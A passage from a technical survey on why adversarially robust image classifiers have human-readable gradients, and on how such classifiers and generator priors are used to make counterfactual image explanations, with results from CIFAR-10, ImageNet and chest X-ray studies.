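1. drew a blurry random starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the training pictures of that class, and
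2. ran 60 steps of projected gradient descent to lower the loss for that class, within an L2 distance of 30 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet.

Image quality was measured with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate network labels each generated picture confidently and the labels vary across pictures. BigGAN and WGAN-GP are models built specifically to generate images.

| Dataset | Real training pictures | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
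|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.22 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |

The ImageNet Inception Score overstates the quality of the robust classifier's pictures. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, the classifier scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues give a likely reason for the inflated Inception Score. Their samples are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other networks, including the one used to calculate that score. The pictures are still recognisable, although the ImageNet classifier that produced them labels only 45% of photographs correctly.

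With small changes, the same procedure filled in missing patches, sharpened low-resolution pictures and turned an amateur's sketches of animals into something like photographs. It could also turn horses into zebras and back, using a classifier trained only on those two classes. But when the classifier was trained against L-infinity attacks instead of L2 attacks, it seems to have associated "horse" with blue sky, and the zebra-to-horse change no longer worked as intended. People could see from the pictures what the classifier had learned.

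Tsipras and colleagues argued that robust training makes a network ignore tiny pixel changes, as people do, so whatever still changes its answer should be something people notice. This explains why the static disappears from the gradient. It doesn't fully explain why the remaining gradient should look like a dog, since a network could also ignore tiny changes by relying on large, smooth patterns that mean nothing to people.

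### Robustness without attacks

Readable gradients might be a peculiarity of training on attacked pictures. To test this, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used another defence, randomised smoothing. The smoothed classifier's output for a picture is the average of a network's outputs over many copies with random noise of strength σ added. The defence comes with a guarantee. If the average probabilities of the top two classes are *p₁* and *p₂*, no L2 change shorter than

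*(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))*

can alter the label, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.64.

Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, without adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent with an L2 budget of 40 still produced images that resembled the target class, though they often lacked overall coherence. For example, one image of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, features of the target class were scattered across the image, while at σ = 1.00 the features tended to form a single object. Adding adversarial training, which is known to strengthen the robustness guarantee, made no large difference to how the images looked. The researchers judged all these results by eye.

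Averaging might have removed the static, since each step of the search used the mean gradient over 20 noisy copies. With a single noisy copy per step, the pictures were only a little less developed, but this is not a clean test because 300 steps also average out noise. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*. They added random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures during otherwise ordinary training and generated images from the resulting classifiers without smoothing. With noise of strength 8/255 the objects were hard to recognise, at 16/255 the shape of a ship was visible, and at 24/255 cars, birds and ships were all recognisable. The three classifiers had almost the same accuracy.

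The toy classifier suggests why training with random noise works like training with attacks. Noise on the idle pixels disturbs the score in proportion to the idle weights, so training can reduce the loss by shrinking those weights. For a linear classifier with a squared loss, adding noise of variance σ² is the same, on average, as adding a penalty of σ²‖w‖². An attack of the same length does more damage, so random noise has to be stronger to have the same effect.

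### Sensitivity off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made this idea precise for networks in general. They split random noise *u* into a part along the data manifold and a part *u_off* at right angles to it, and compared two quantities:

- the average squared change in the output caused by *u_off*, divided by the average squared change caused by the whole of *u*
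- the fraction of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold.

They proved that for very small noise the two are equal. In the toy example, 99% (100/101) of the squared gradient points off the manifold before adversarial training, still 95% after the two updates above, and none with the best weights.

The theorem is close to a restatement, because a tiny change in the input changes the output by the gradient times that change. The more interesting claim is that robust training shrinks the off-manifold part of the gradient first. Srinivas and colleagues argue this for training that adds a penalty λ‖∇f‖² to the loss. The penalty applies equally in all directions, but shrinking the gradient along the manifold makes the classifier worse at separating real pictures, while shrinking it in other directions does not. They admit that they have no rigorous proof that the off-manifold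 part shrinks first in deep networks.

They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at many strengths, and estimated the manifold around each picture with an autoencoder that compresses images to 128 numbers. To measure readability without human judges, they compared each gradient with the score of a diffusion model. The score is the direction in which a picture becomes more probable according to the generator. The results fell into three ranges:

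1. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it, and the gradients looked like noise.
2. With more, off-manifold sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. Accuracy held up, and the similarity to the diffusion score rose to its peak.
3. With still more, sensitivity along the manifold fell too. Accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients became less readable again.

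The pattern was the same for gradient penalties, random noise and projected gradient descent, and an over-trained ImageNet model at 64 by 64 pixels showed the same decline.

The same paper suggests why the gradient shows the object and not the background. A classifier that knew the true probability of every class wouldn't use parts of the picture that are independent of the class, so its gradient there would be zero. The paper tests this on MNIST by adding a letter "A" above or below each digit, where it carries no information about the class. A plain network was less sensitive to noise on the "A" than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for a robust network.

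They also make the stronger proposal that gradients are readable exactly when they are confined to the informative part of the picture. Tsipras's toy example contradicts this. Its most accurate classifier gives the visible feature a weight of about 2.94 and each of the 10,000 noisy features a weight of 0.06. Every feature is informative, but about four-fifths of the squared gradient falls on the noisy ones, which nobody could read. Readability must instead come from the classifier using informative features that are large enough for people to see. Robust training favours these features because an attacker can easily reverse the faint ones.

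The measurement also has a weakness. The diffusion score covers everything that makes a picture probable, including backgrounds that several classes share, while an ideal classifier's gradient would leave those backgrounds out. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a stand-in.

### The classifier as a density model

Zhu and colleagues start from the observation that a classifier's scores can double as a model of which images are probable. They define the energy of a picture with a label as minus the score for that label,

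*E(x, y) = −f_y(x)*

and the energy of the picture alone as

*E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(f_k(x))*

Low energy means high probability. The usual loss equals *E(x, y) − E(x)*. For the portrait with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, *E(x, y)* is −1.2 and *E(x)* is −1.57, so the loss is 0.37.

In energy terms, an adversarial example is a point of high energy close to a real picture. Adversarial training finds such points and lowers their energy, so the energy becomes low and flat around real data. Following the gradient downhill from a random start should then lead to a realistic picture. In a plain classifier, the low-energy region lies away from real pictures, and the search ends up there. During 50 rounds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the attacks raised *E(x, y)* and the weight updates lowered it again, but the updates had no consistent effect on *E(x)*.

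This suggested that *E(x)* only adds irrelevant noise to the generated pictures, and leaving it out of the search did improve them. Changing the training to work on *E(x, y)* directly then raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 from 7.50 to 8.80. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) also reports better CIFAR-10 samples from combining the two kinds of training than from either alone.

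The classification loss doesn't determine the energies, which is a problem for this account. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter a plain classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. A simple way to do this is to add the same function *g(x)* to all the class scores. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they stay the same, but every energy changes by −*g(x)*.

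Adversarial training can't protect against this manipulation, because the attack follows the gradient of the loss and *g* cancels out of the loss. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* suggests that it does protect against manipulation of this kind, because the attack uses the gradient. Unless the training objective explicitly includes the energy, any sensible energies in robust classifiers must come partly from how networks and optimisers behave.

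### Budgets that are too small or too large

All of these accounts fit the ordinary case, so extreme cases are a better test of them. The entries for shared insensitivity are inferred from the argument, since Tsipras et al. did not state them explicitly.

| Account | Very small budget | Very large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Shared insensitivity | Static remains, because few invisible changes are ruled out | Readability falls once the budget includes changes people notice |
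| Off-manifold sensitivity | Static remains while the off-manifold part of the gradient dominates | Readability and accuracy fall together once sensitivity along the manifold drops |
| Energy | Poor pictures, because the energy is still steep around real data | No reason given for a decline |

The measured peak in readability supports the accounts that predict a decline at both ends, but only the off-manifold account provides a measurement for locating the peak. The toy classifier shows the same pattern. Above ε = 1, which is half the distance between the two classes, an attacker can make their images identical. The worst-case margin is then negative for any nonzero weights, so the best classifier ignores the image and its gradient is zero.

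It is less clear which training budgets count as "very small". *MAGIC* (2022), which generates images from a classifier trained with a deliberately low budget to preserve accuracy, reports that gradients become more structured as the budget, ε, increases. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) cites work by Aggarwal and colleagues that found readable gradients in classifiers trained with small budgets. Raising the CIFAR-10 budget from 0.5 to 1.0 made almost no difference to Santurkar's generated images. The useful range therefore seems fairly wide, at least for people judging by eye.

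The horse and zebra classifier fails in a different way, which no perturbation budget fixes. If blue sky predicts "horse" in the training pictures, then sky is informative, visible and part of realistic images, so all three accounts allow a gradient that adds sky. Richer training data might correct this, as Santurkar and colleagues suggest.

### Training for readable gradients directly

Ganz and colleagues asked whether the connection also runs the other way, so that a classifier trained to have readable gradients becomes robust. They never showed the network an altered picture. Instead they added a term to the usual loss:

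*L(x, y) + λ · Σₜ [1 − cos(∇f_t(x), g_t(x))]*

Here *f_t* is the classifier's score for class *t*, *g_t(x)* is a target direction, and the cosine is 1 when the two directions agree. They tried simple targets, such as the direction from *x* to the nearest image in a set from class *t*. They also derived targets from a diffusion model by subtracting its score for images in general from its score for images of class *t*.

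This works perfectly on the toy classifier. The direction from a class A image to a class B image involves only pixel 1, so matching the gradient to it removes the idle weights, and the smallest change that flips the class then has length 1. The CIFAR-10 test used a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Under L2 attack, 0.5 | Under L-infinity attack, 8/255 |
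|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearest-picture targets | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Diffusion targets | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

A vision transformer, a newer type of network, did better on all three measures when trained with the diffusion targets (85.8%, 61.0% and 22.1%) than with L2 adversarial training (72.8%, 43.0% and 8.1%). The diffusion targets also did much better on STL, which has only 5,000 training pictures. A larger λ gave both more readable gradients and more robustness. Adding the extra term to existing adversarial training methods raised robustness against the attack used in training by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points.

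These results show that training gradients towards sensible targets produces considerable robustness, but not that every classifier with readable gradients is robust. Adding a common function *g(x)* to all the scores could make each class's gradient look like a face without moving the decision boundary. Ganz's loss excludes this trick because its target direction is different for every class. On the transformer, the simple targets gave almost no protection against L-infinity attacks (about 0.2%), though they gave 14% to 15% against L2 attacks. Ganz and colleagues suspect that their method generally does better against L2 attacks because it uses the cosine, a measure from L2 geometry.

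### Image-text encoders and other recent models

Most of this work used ResNets with a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which is trained on captioned pictures, turns an image and a text into lists of numbers that are similar when the two match. Many systems that answer questions about images use its image encoder. Adversarial training from scratch takes a lot of computation at CLIP's scale, so researchers usually take a pretrained CLIP encoder and train it further on adversarial images, as *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes.

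Robust CLIP image encoders also seem to have readable gradients. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that they can generate images much as robust classifiers do. The researchers started from different random images and searched from each for an image whose encoding matched a given picture's. They recovered several versions with the same content, some of them mirrored. They could also search for an image that matches any piece of text, so they were not limited to a fixed list of classes.

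*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applied the same kind of training to CLIP's text encoder and found that it also became easier to invert and interpret. The experiments left out the largest encoders, so there is less evidence about them.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct a person's face from a classifier trained to recognise them. More robust classifiers generally had more recognisable gradients, and those of adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. An attacker can use such readable gradients to recover private training data.

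*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* provides evidence on the other side. It compares the directions in which natural images vary most with those in which a model's "perceptual manifold" (roughly, the set of inputs the model confidently assigns to a class) varies most. The overlap was about what chance would give for plain models and only slightly higher for the most robust ones. This is compatible with readable gradients, which describe the classifier's behaviour near a starting picture. A search that begins at a photograph can pass through recognisable images even if most of the inputs the classifier labels as dogs look nothing like dogs.

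## Counterfactual images made directly from a robust classifier

If the portrait classifier has gone through adversarial training, invisible noise no longer makes it output "smiling". Its gradients highlight features that people can recognize, so an attack aimed at that label should change the mouth instead. The attack then produces a counterfactual image without needing a generator to keep it realistic.

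### Attacks of a fixed size

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) presented an early version of the idea in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. They were unhappy with heatmaps, which colour the regions of a picture that seem to matter to a network. They compared two popular heatmap methods with an ordinary attack on a network that looked for lung nodules in chest X-rays. The invisible change that altered the network's answer hardly overlapped with the regions the heatmaps marked. This is weaker evidence against heatmaps than Woods and colleagues suggest, since a region can matter to the present answer without being the place where the smallest change would alter that answer.

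Woods and his co-authors made their networks robust mainly by penalising outputs that change quickly when the pixels change. An ordinary attack stops once the label flips, but even in these networks the decision boundary was sometimes too close to the picture for the change to show anything. They therefore modified the attack to aim for a chosen size of change, regardless of the boundary. It follows the gradient of the wanted class's probability until the change exceeds that size, shrinks the change until it is back within the limit, and repeats both steps.

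In one example, they applied this to a photograph of a sandwich, changing each value by about 19 brightness steps on average. Aiming for "donut" put a hole where the bun had a wrinkle. Aiming for "sandwich", the correct label, exposed the filling and the beginnings of some lettuce. Aiming for "horse" added legs and turned a textured patch into a saddle.

The robust networks trained by Woods and colleagues lost a lot of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one of them labelled 68.4% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 90.9% for an adversarially trained network from Mądry's group. It was more accurate than that network only under attacks with an L2 length above about 0.7, and Woods and colleagues say that people would generally not notice a change of that size.

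### Maximising the target class within a budget

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, turned the attack into a definition. Their counterfactual image for a picture *x* and a target class *t* is the solution of

*maximise p_t(z) subject to ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε and all values of z between 0 and 1*

where *p_t(z)* is the probability that the classifier gives class *t* for the image *z*. This is a targeted attack with an L2 budget. The target can also be the class that the classifier already predicts, in which case the result shows what would make it more certain.

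The resulting image is usually not the closest one with the new label, so in Freiesleben's strict sense it is a contrastive explanation, not a counterfactual. The search continues after the label has flipped, because more changes can still raise the new label's probability. A viewer therefore can't assume that every visible change was necessary for the flip.

The same search fails on a plain classifier. For any target class, it reaches a very high probability almost at once by adding only fine-grained noise. Augustin and colleagues wanted the classifier itself to learn which changes are meaningful, so they did not restrict the search with a generator.

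Adversarial training alone did not satisfy them, because it leaves classifiers overconfident about pictures that show none of their classes. If a classifier already calls a random texture "dog" with near certainty, a high probability tells the viewer little about whether a dog has appeared. Their training method, RATIO, therefore combines two kinds of pictures:

*minimise: average over training pictures of [ max ‖δ‖ ≤ ε₁ of L(x + δ, y) ] + λ · average over other pictures of [ max ‖δ‖ ≤ ε₂ of L(x + δ, uniform) ]*

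The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second uses pictures from outside the classifier's task, and "uniform" means that the classifier should give every class the same probability. The inner maximization searches for the small change to such a picture that makes the classifier most confident, and the weight update then lowers that confidence. For CIFAR-10, these pictures came from a collection of 80 million tiny images, and training used ε₁ = 0.25 or 0.5 and ε₂ = 1.

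The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The last column is the average probability of the top class on pictures from other sources, which would ideally be 10% because there are ten classes.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under L2 attack, 0.5 | Top probability on other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial, 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
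| Adversarial, 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 31.9% |

RATIO with the smaller attack budget is as robust as adversarial training with the larger one, and it makes fewer mistakes on unaltered images. Its second loss term, which covers out-of-distribution images, seems to produce some robustness by itself. A network trained against attacks on only those images still had 52.3% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

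Most of the counterfactual images started from test pictures that all the models had misclassified. The search ran for 500 steps towards the true label and towards the wrong one. With the robust models, pointed ears appeared for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer, often at an L2 distance of only 1 from the starting picture. The paper also included 48 randomly selected results, so that readers did not have to rely on the best ones.

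RATIO's CIFAR-10 images looked about as good as those from adversarial training with a budget of 0.5, so the readable changes come mainly from robustness, which both methods provide. RATIO had a clearer advantage on photographs of house numbers, where adversarial training with the small budget left strong distortions. It also did better when the search started from an unrelated picture, because the probability it assigned to a class tended to rise only as features of that class appeared.

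The second term can also make the images worse. On CIFAR-100, most failures involved the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man". The collection of other pictures contains many people, so training had probably taught the classifier to be unsure about them. On larger photographs, the search often produced a see-through animal over the scene, or several dog heads instead of one. Augustin and colleagues blamed the L2 budget, which favours many small changes, and suggested one that favours more localised changes.

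### Why L2 changes spill into the background

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, took up that suggestion. They replaced L2 with the L1.5 norm, which lies between L1 and L2:

*‖δ‖₁.₅ = (Σ |δᵢ|^1.5)^(2/3)*

The perturbation set contains every image with valid pixel values whose L1.5 distance from the original is at most ε, with ε = 50 for ImageNet photographs.

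The norm affects how the change is spread across pixel values. Suppose the score is linear, with gradient *gᵢ* for pixel value *i*. If no value reaches 0 or 1, the change that raises the score most within an L*p* budget, for *p* above 1, alters each value by an amount proportional to *|gᵢ|^(1/(p−1))*. The exponent is 1 for L2 and 2 for L1.5, so a background value with a tenth of the strongest gradient gets a tenth of the largest change under L2 but a hundredth under L1.5.

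Suppose 1,000 values on the object have a gradient of 1 and 100,000 values in the background have a gradient of 0.1. Under L2, about 91% of the total absolute change is in the background, and half of the rise in the score comes from there. Under L1.5, these shares fall to 50% and 9%. L1 changes only the values with the largest gradients and pushes each one to its limit, which fits the unnaturally coloured single pixels that Boreiko and colleagues saw in their L1 images.

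### The Auto-Frank-Wolfe steps

Projected gradient descent needs a quick way to pull an image back into the allowed set, and none is available for L1.5, so Boreiko and colleagues adapted the Frank-Wolfe optimisation algorithm, which keeps the image inside the set at every step.

1. Calculate the gradient of the target class's log-probability at the current image *x*.
2. Pretend that the log-probability is linear, and find the image *s* in the whole allowed set where it would be highest. The formula above gives the answer, with each value capped where it reaches 0 or 1.
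3. Move part of the way towards *s*, to *(1 − γ)x + γs*.
4. Return to step 1.

The set is convex and contains both *x* and *s*, so it also contains every point on the line between them, and no projection is needed. "Auto" refers to how the step size is chosen. In round *k* it is *γ = M/(2 + √k)*, where *M* starts at 2 and drops by a quarter whenever progress stalls. Without such drops, γ would fall from about 1 at the start to about 0.2 after 75 rounds. The researchers ran 75 rounds from each of five random starts and kept the image with the highest target probability. The automatic schedule beat all the fixed schedules they tried at 75 rounds and came second at 25 and 125.

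### What the evaluation found

For ImageNet, they took a ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks and briefly trained it further against L1 and L-infinity attacks. They showed 18 machine-learning researchers counterfactual images for 94 cases, made with three different norms, and asked which images had each of three qualities. They also calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance and, for 2,048 photographs with outlined objects, measured how much the main changes overlapped with the object.

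| | L1, ε = 400 | L1.5, ε = 50 | L2, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Overlap with the object (1 is perfect) | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The L1.5 images scored higher than the L2 images on realism and subtlety, by margins unlikely to be due to chance, and the two were equally good at showing the target class. But participants called fewer than four in ten of the L1.5 images realistic. None of these measures tests whether people learned how the classifier decides.

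The images also revealed that the classifier had learned to associate some classes with irrelevant features. Images for "granny smith" apples contained text-like marks, those for "white shark" showed the bars of diving cages, and those for "tench", a fish that anglers like to hold up for photos, had human fingers.

A mostly unchanged background may give the viewer the false impression that the classifier ignores it. The L2 search changes the background because the classifier responds to it, even if only weakly. In the calculation above, the classifier is the same under both norms, but the background accounts for half of the rise in the L2 image and a tenth in the L1.5 image. The L1.5 image is easier to read but shows less of the many weak influences on the classifier. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on scenery should probably look at both images.

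### Accuracy, budgets and artefacts

Robust training still lowers accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard, published up to 2024, with plain ones. The middle column of the table includes only classifiers for which Bunzel knew the accuracy of a plain network with the same design. The last column compares the ten most robust classifiers with the best plain one trained without extra data.

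| Dataset and training budget | Average loss against the same design | Loss of the ten most robust against the best plain classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 7.9 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 14.0 points | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) names this loss of accuracy as the drawback of using robust models for counterfactual images. The loss was larger in the experiments of Boreiko and colleagues, where the plain ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly and the robust one 57.5%. Larger networks have since done better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a robust Swin-L network with 79.7%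 accuracy on unaltered photographs and 62.3% under strong attack.

That figure may understate the loss of accuracy needed for good counterfactual images, because the Swin-L network was trained against L-infinity attacks. Boreiko and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained this way was more accurate than one trained against L2 attacks (62.4% against 57.9%) but produced worse L1.5 images, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 23.8 against 16.4. One more round of training against several norms improved the distance to 15.1 but reduced accuracy to 57.6%.

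The result also depends on the size of the training and search budgets. On CIFAR-10, an L2 training budget of 0.1 was too small for realistic images, budgets from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar images, and distortions increased again at 1.0. No single search budget suits every picture. Turning a cougar into a cheetah takes a few spots, while other changes need a different shape or colour throughout. Boreiko and colleagues recommend letting the viewer vary the budget and watch the image change, but this leaves a customer with a series of pictures instead of one answer.

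If the budget is too small for the change to the new class, the search leaves artefacts. It could not turn a black and white soccer ball into a tennis ball, because nearly every pixel would have had to change a lot to become yellow. When the search tried to turn a flagpole into a crutch, the result was a ghostly crutch on top of the pole. A low classifier probability for the new class sometimes reveals these failures. Successful images usually reached 97% or more, while the tennis ball stayed below 80% even at a budget of 100.

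A robust classifier can also be confident about an image that people read differently. Reznik and colleagues used a generator to make 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, because on every image one classifier in the pair agreed with the person and the other disagreed. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust training therefore moves a classifier's categories only part of the way towards human ones, at least on images chosen to be difficult.

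### Explaining a classifier that nobody has deployed

The main objection to all these methods is that they explain the wrong model. If a hospital uses a plain classifier, an image showing what would have changed a robust classifier's answer does not explain the hospital's decision. Even if the two networks have the same design and training images, robust training removes the reliance on faint features that often determine the plain classifier's answer.

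The toy classifier with faint pixels shows that a counterfactual image for a robust classifier may not be one for the plain classifier. If a robust version ignored the faint pixels, the counterfactual for its answer "A" would be an image in which pixel 1 changes from 1 to −1. In the plain version, the faint pixels still add 1 to the score, so the same image scores exactly 0, which puts it on the boundary without flipping the label.

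An engineer can at least run such an image through the plain classifier. If the label flips there too, "if the photograph had looked like this, the classifier would have given a different label" is true of the deployed model. But the image would still not be the closest one that flips the label, and it would not show the invisible patterns that the plain classifier uses.

The usual reply is to deploy the robust classifier, so that the model being explained is the one making the decisions. Augustin and colleagues intended this, since they wanted a single classifier that is accurate, robust and explainable. Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers*, go further and argue that methods which keep the classifier fixed miss a chance to make it more robust. They train the classifier together with a network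 that produces counterfactual images. But on photographs of apples with and without worm damage, their ResNet18 version was 83.6% accurate, compared with 93.2% with conventional training.

Whether the reply works depends on who is asking and how serious mistakes are. A developer choosing a new classifier for small images might accept RATIO's loss of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, or 26 more errors per thousand images, particularly if attacks are a concern. The average loss on ImageNet would mean 85 more errors per thousand. If the images are X-rays, clearer explanations may not be worth the extra errors. Replacing the model also doesn't help a patient who wants to know why last year's plain classifier missed a nodule, or an outside auditor who can't retrain anything.

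The robust classifier can still suggest flaws to look for in the plain one. Many training photographs of granny smith apples carry a stock-photo agency's watermark, which explains the text-like marks. Boreiko and colleagues added this watermark to test photographs and gave them to classifiers without adversarial training. The share of "granny smith" answers that were correct fell from 90.3% to 53.2% for a plain ResNet-50, and from 90.3% to 68.3% for a much more accurate network. The robust classifier had revealed a flaw in the training data that also affected the plain ones. This approach works for patterns that both kinds of classifier learn from the same pictures, and each suspected flaw needs to be tested on the deployed model.

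The alternative is to leave the plain classifier unchanged and restrict the search with a generator. Boreiko and colleagues, however, preferred to work without a generator so that the images would show only the classifier's behaviour. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, similarly object that methods relying on additional image encoders and generators neglect the classifier's own features and decision boundaries.

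## Limiting the search to images a generator can produce

Invisible noise can flip the label of a classifier that hasn't been retrained to resist it, so a counterfactual search on such a classifier needs another way to keep noise out of the image. A generator can do this because it turns a latent code into a realistic image. The search varies the code and runs the classifier on the resulting images, so it can return only images that the generator can produce. This restriction is called a generator prior.

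### Searching over codes

With *G* for the generator and *E* for the encoder, as before, the search for the nearest picture with another label becomes

*minimise ‖z − E(x)‖ subject to h(G(z)) = y′*

and the counterfactual image is *G(z)*. This is the earlier optimisation problem with a change of variable. The code replaces the picture, and distance now means distance between codes. The natural-adversarial-example attack and the counterfactual method C-CHVAE both solve this problem, so using a generator doesn't by itself make the result an explanation.

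The search can still follow a gradient. The gradient of the score with respect to the code is *Jᵀ∇f*, where ∇*f* is the input gradient and the Jacobian *J* holds the rate at which each pixel value changes with each number in the code. If no change to the code can move the picture in some direction, the slope of the score in that direction has no effect on the search, however steep it is.

In the first toy example, with one useful pixel and 10,000 idle ones, real images differ only in pixel 1, so the generator can be *G(z) = (z, 0, …, 0)*. The classifier's score for *G(z)* is then *z*. The class A image has code *z* = 1, and the score reaches zero at *z* = 0. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is therefore (−1, 0, …, 0), which has length 1, while the search over pixels found one of length 0.0995. Adversarial training also lengthened the smallest flip to 1, but by removing the idle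 weights. A generator prior leaves the classifier unchanged, so an attacker who edits pixels directly can still use those weights.

### Why steps in the code stay near real pictures

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, explain why this also works, approximately, for less tidy data. Their main generator is a normalising flow, a network that can run forwards and backwards and whose code has as many numbers as the picture. A flow can produce every possible pixel array, including the noise copy of the portrait, so it doesn't rule out any direction completely, but it changes how far each step goes.

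Their search takes small steps that raise the probability *f_t* of the target class until it passes a chosen confidence. A step of size α on the pixels moves the picture by *α · ∇f_t*. A step of the same size on the code moves it by approximately

*α · JJᵀ∇f_t*

The factor *JJᵀ* multiplies the slope in each direction by the square of how much the generator stretches codes in that direction. A generator that reproduces the data well stretches codes a lot along the data manifold, where real pictures vary, and very little perpendicular to it.

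Suppose the idle pixels of the toy vary slightly in real images, by about 0.01, and the flow is *G(z) = (z₁, 0.01z₂, 0.01z₃, …)*. A step on the pixels moves each idle pixel by 0.1 for every unit it moves pixel 1, and the idle pixels together account for 99% of the change in the score. A step on the code moves each idle pixel by only 0.00001 for every unit it moves pixel 1, and the idle pixels together account for 1% of the change.

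Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the multiplier for off-manifold directions shrinks to zero as the data become thinner in those directions. They assume that

- the data lie within a small distance δ of a surface that has far fewer dimensions than the picture has pixel values,
- for a flow, the distribution of generated pictures is close to that of real ones, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) below some number smaller than 1, and
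- for other generators, every picture on the surface is one that the generator can draw, and its pictures extend beyond the surface in each off-surface direction in which they can vary at all.

In the proof for flows, a small divergence means that most generated images lie within the thin layer around the surface. The thinner the layer, the more the generator must compress the codes to fit them into it, so a step across the layer becomes very short.

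This result holds in the limit of zero thickness, but real data have some thickness. A large classifier gradient can also offset the multiplier. If the idle weights in the last example were 1 instead of 0.1, the idle pixels would supply half of the change in the score even when the search moves the code. The label would then flip with pixel 1 only halfway to the boundary, and a viewer would not see why.

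*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) argues that standard generators don't preserve the shape of the data, so a path through the codes can still leave the manifold. If real pictures form two separate groups, for example, a continuous path between them has to cross the gap. The paper proposes measuring distances between codes with a geometry derived from the generator, which must also estimate its own uncertainty reliably.

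*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) measures how far a finished change followed the manifold by the fraction of the change's squared length that lies along the manifold at the starting picture. In the first toy example, the smallest change in pixel space that flips the classification would score 1%, and the flip found with the generator would score 100%.

### The experiments with flows

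The first test used points on a helix in three-dimensional space, with the upper half as one class and the lower half as the other. Because the shape of the helix is known exactly, Dombrowski and her co-authors could measure how far each search moved a point off it. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median final distance from the helix was 2.34 when the search moved the points directly and 0.01 when it moved their codes.

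They then used three image datasets and aimed for 99% confidence in the new class. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple, separately trained classifier used as a check.

| Pictures | Change | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of the simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 4 to 9 | 99% | 92% |
| CelebA, portraits of celebrities | not blond to blond | 94% | 85% |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | healthy to enlarged heart | 86% | 70% |

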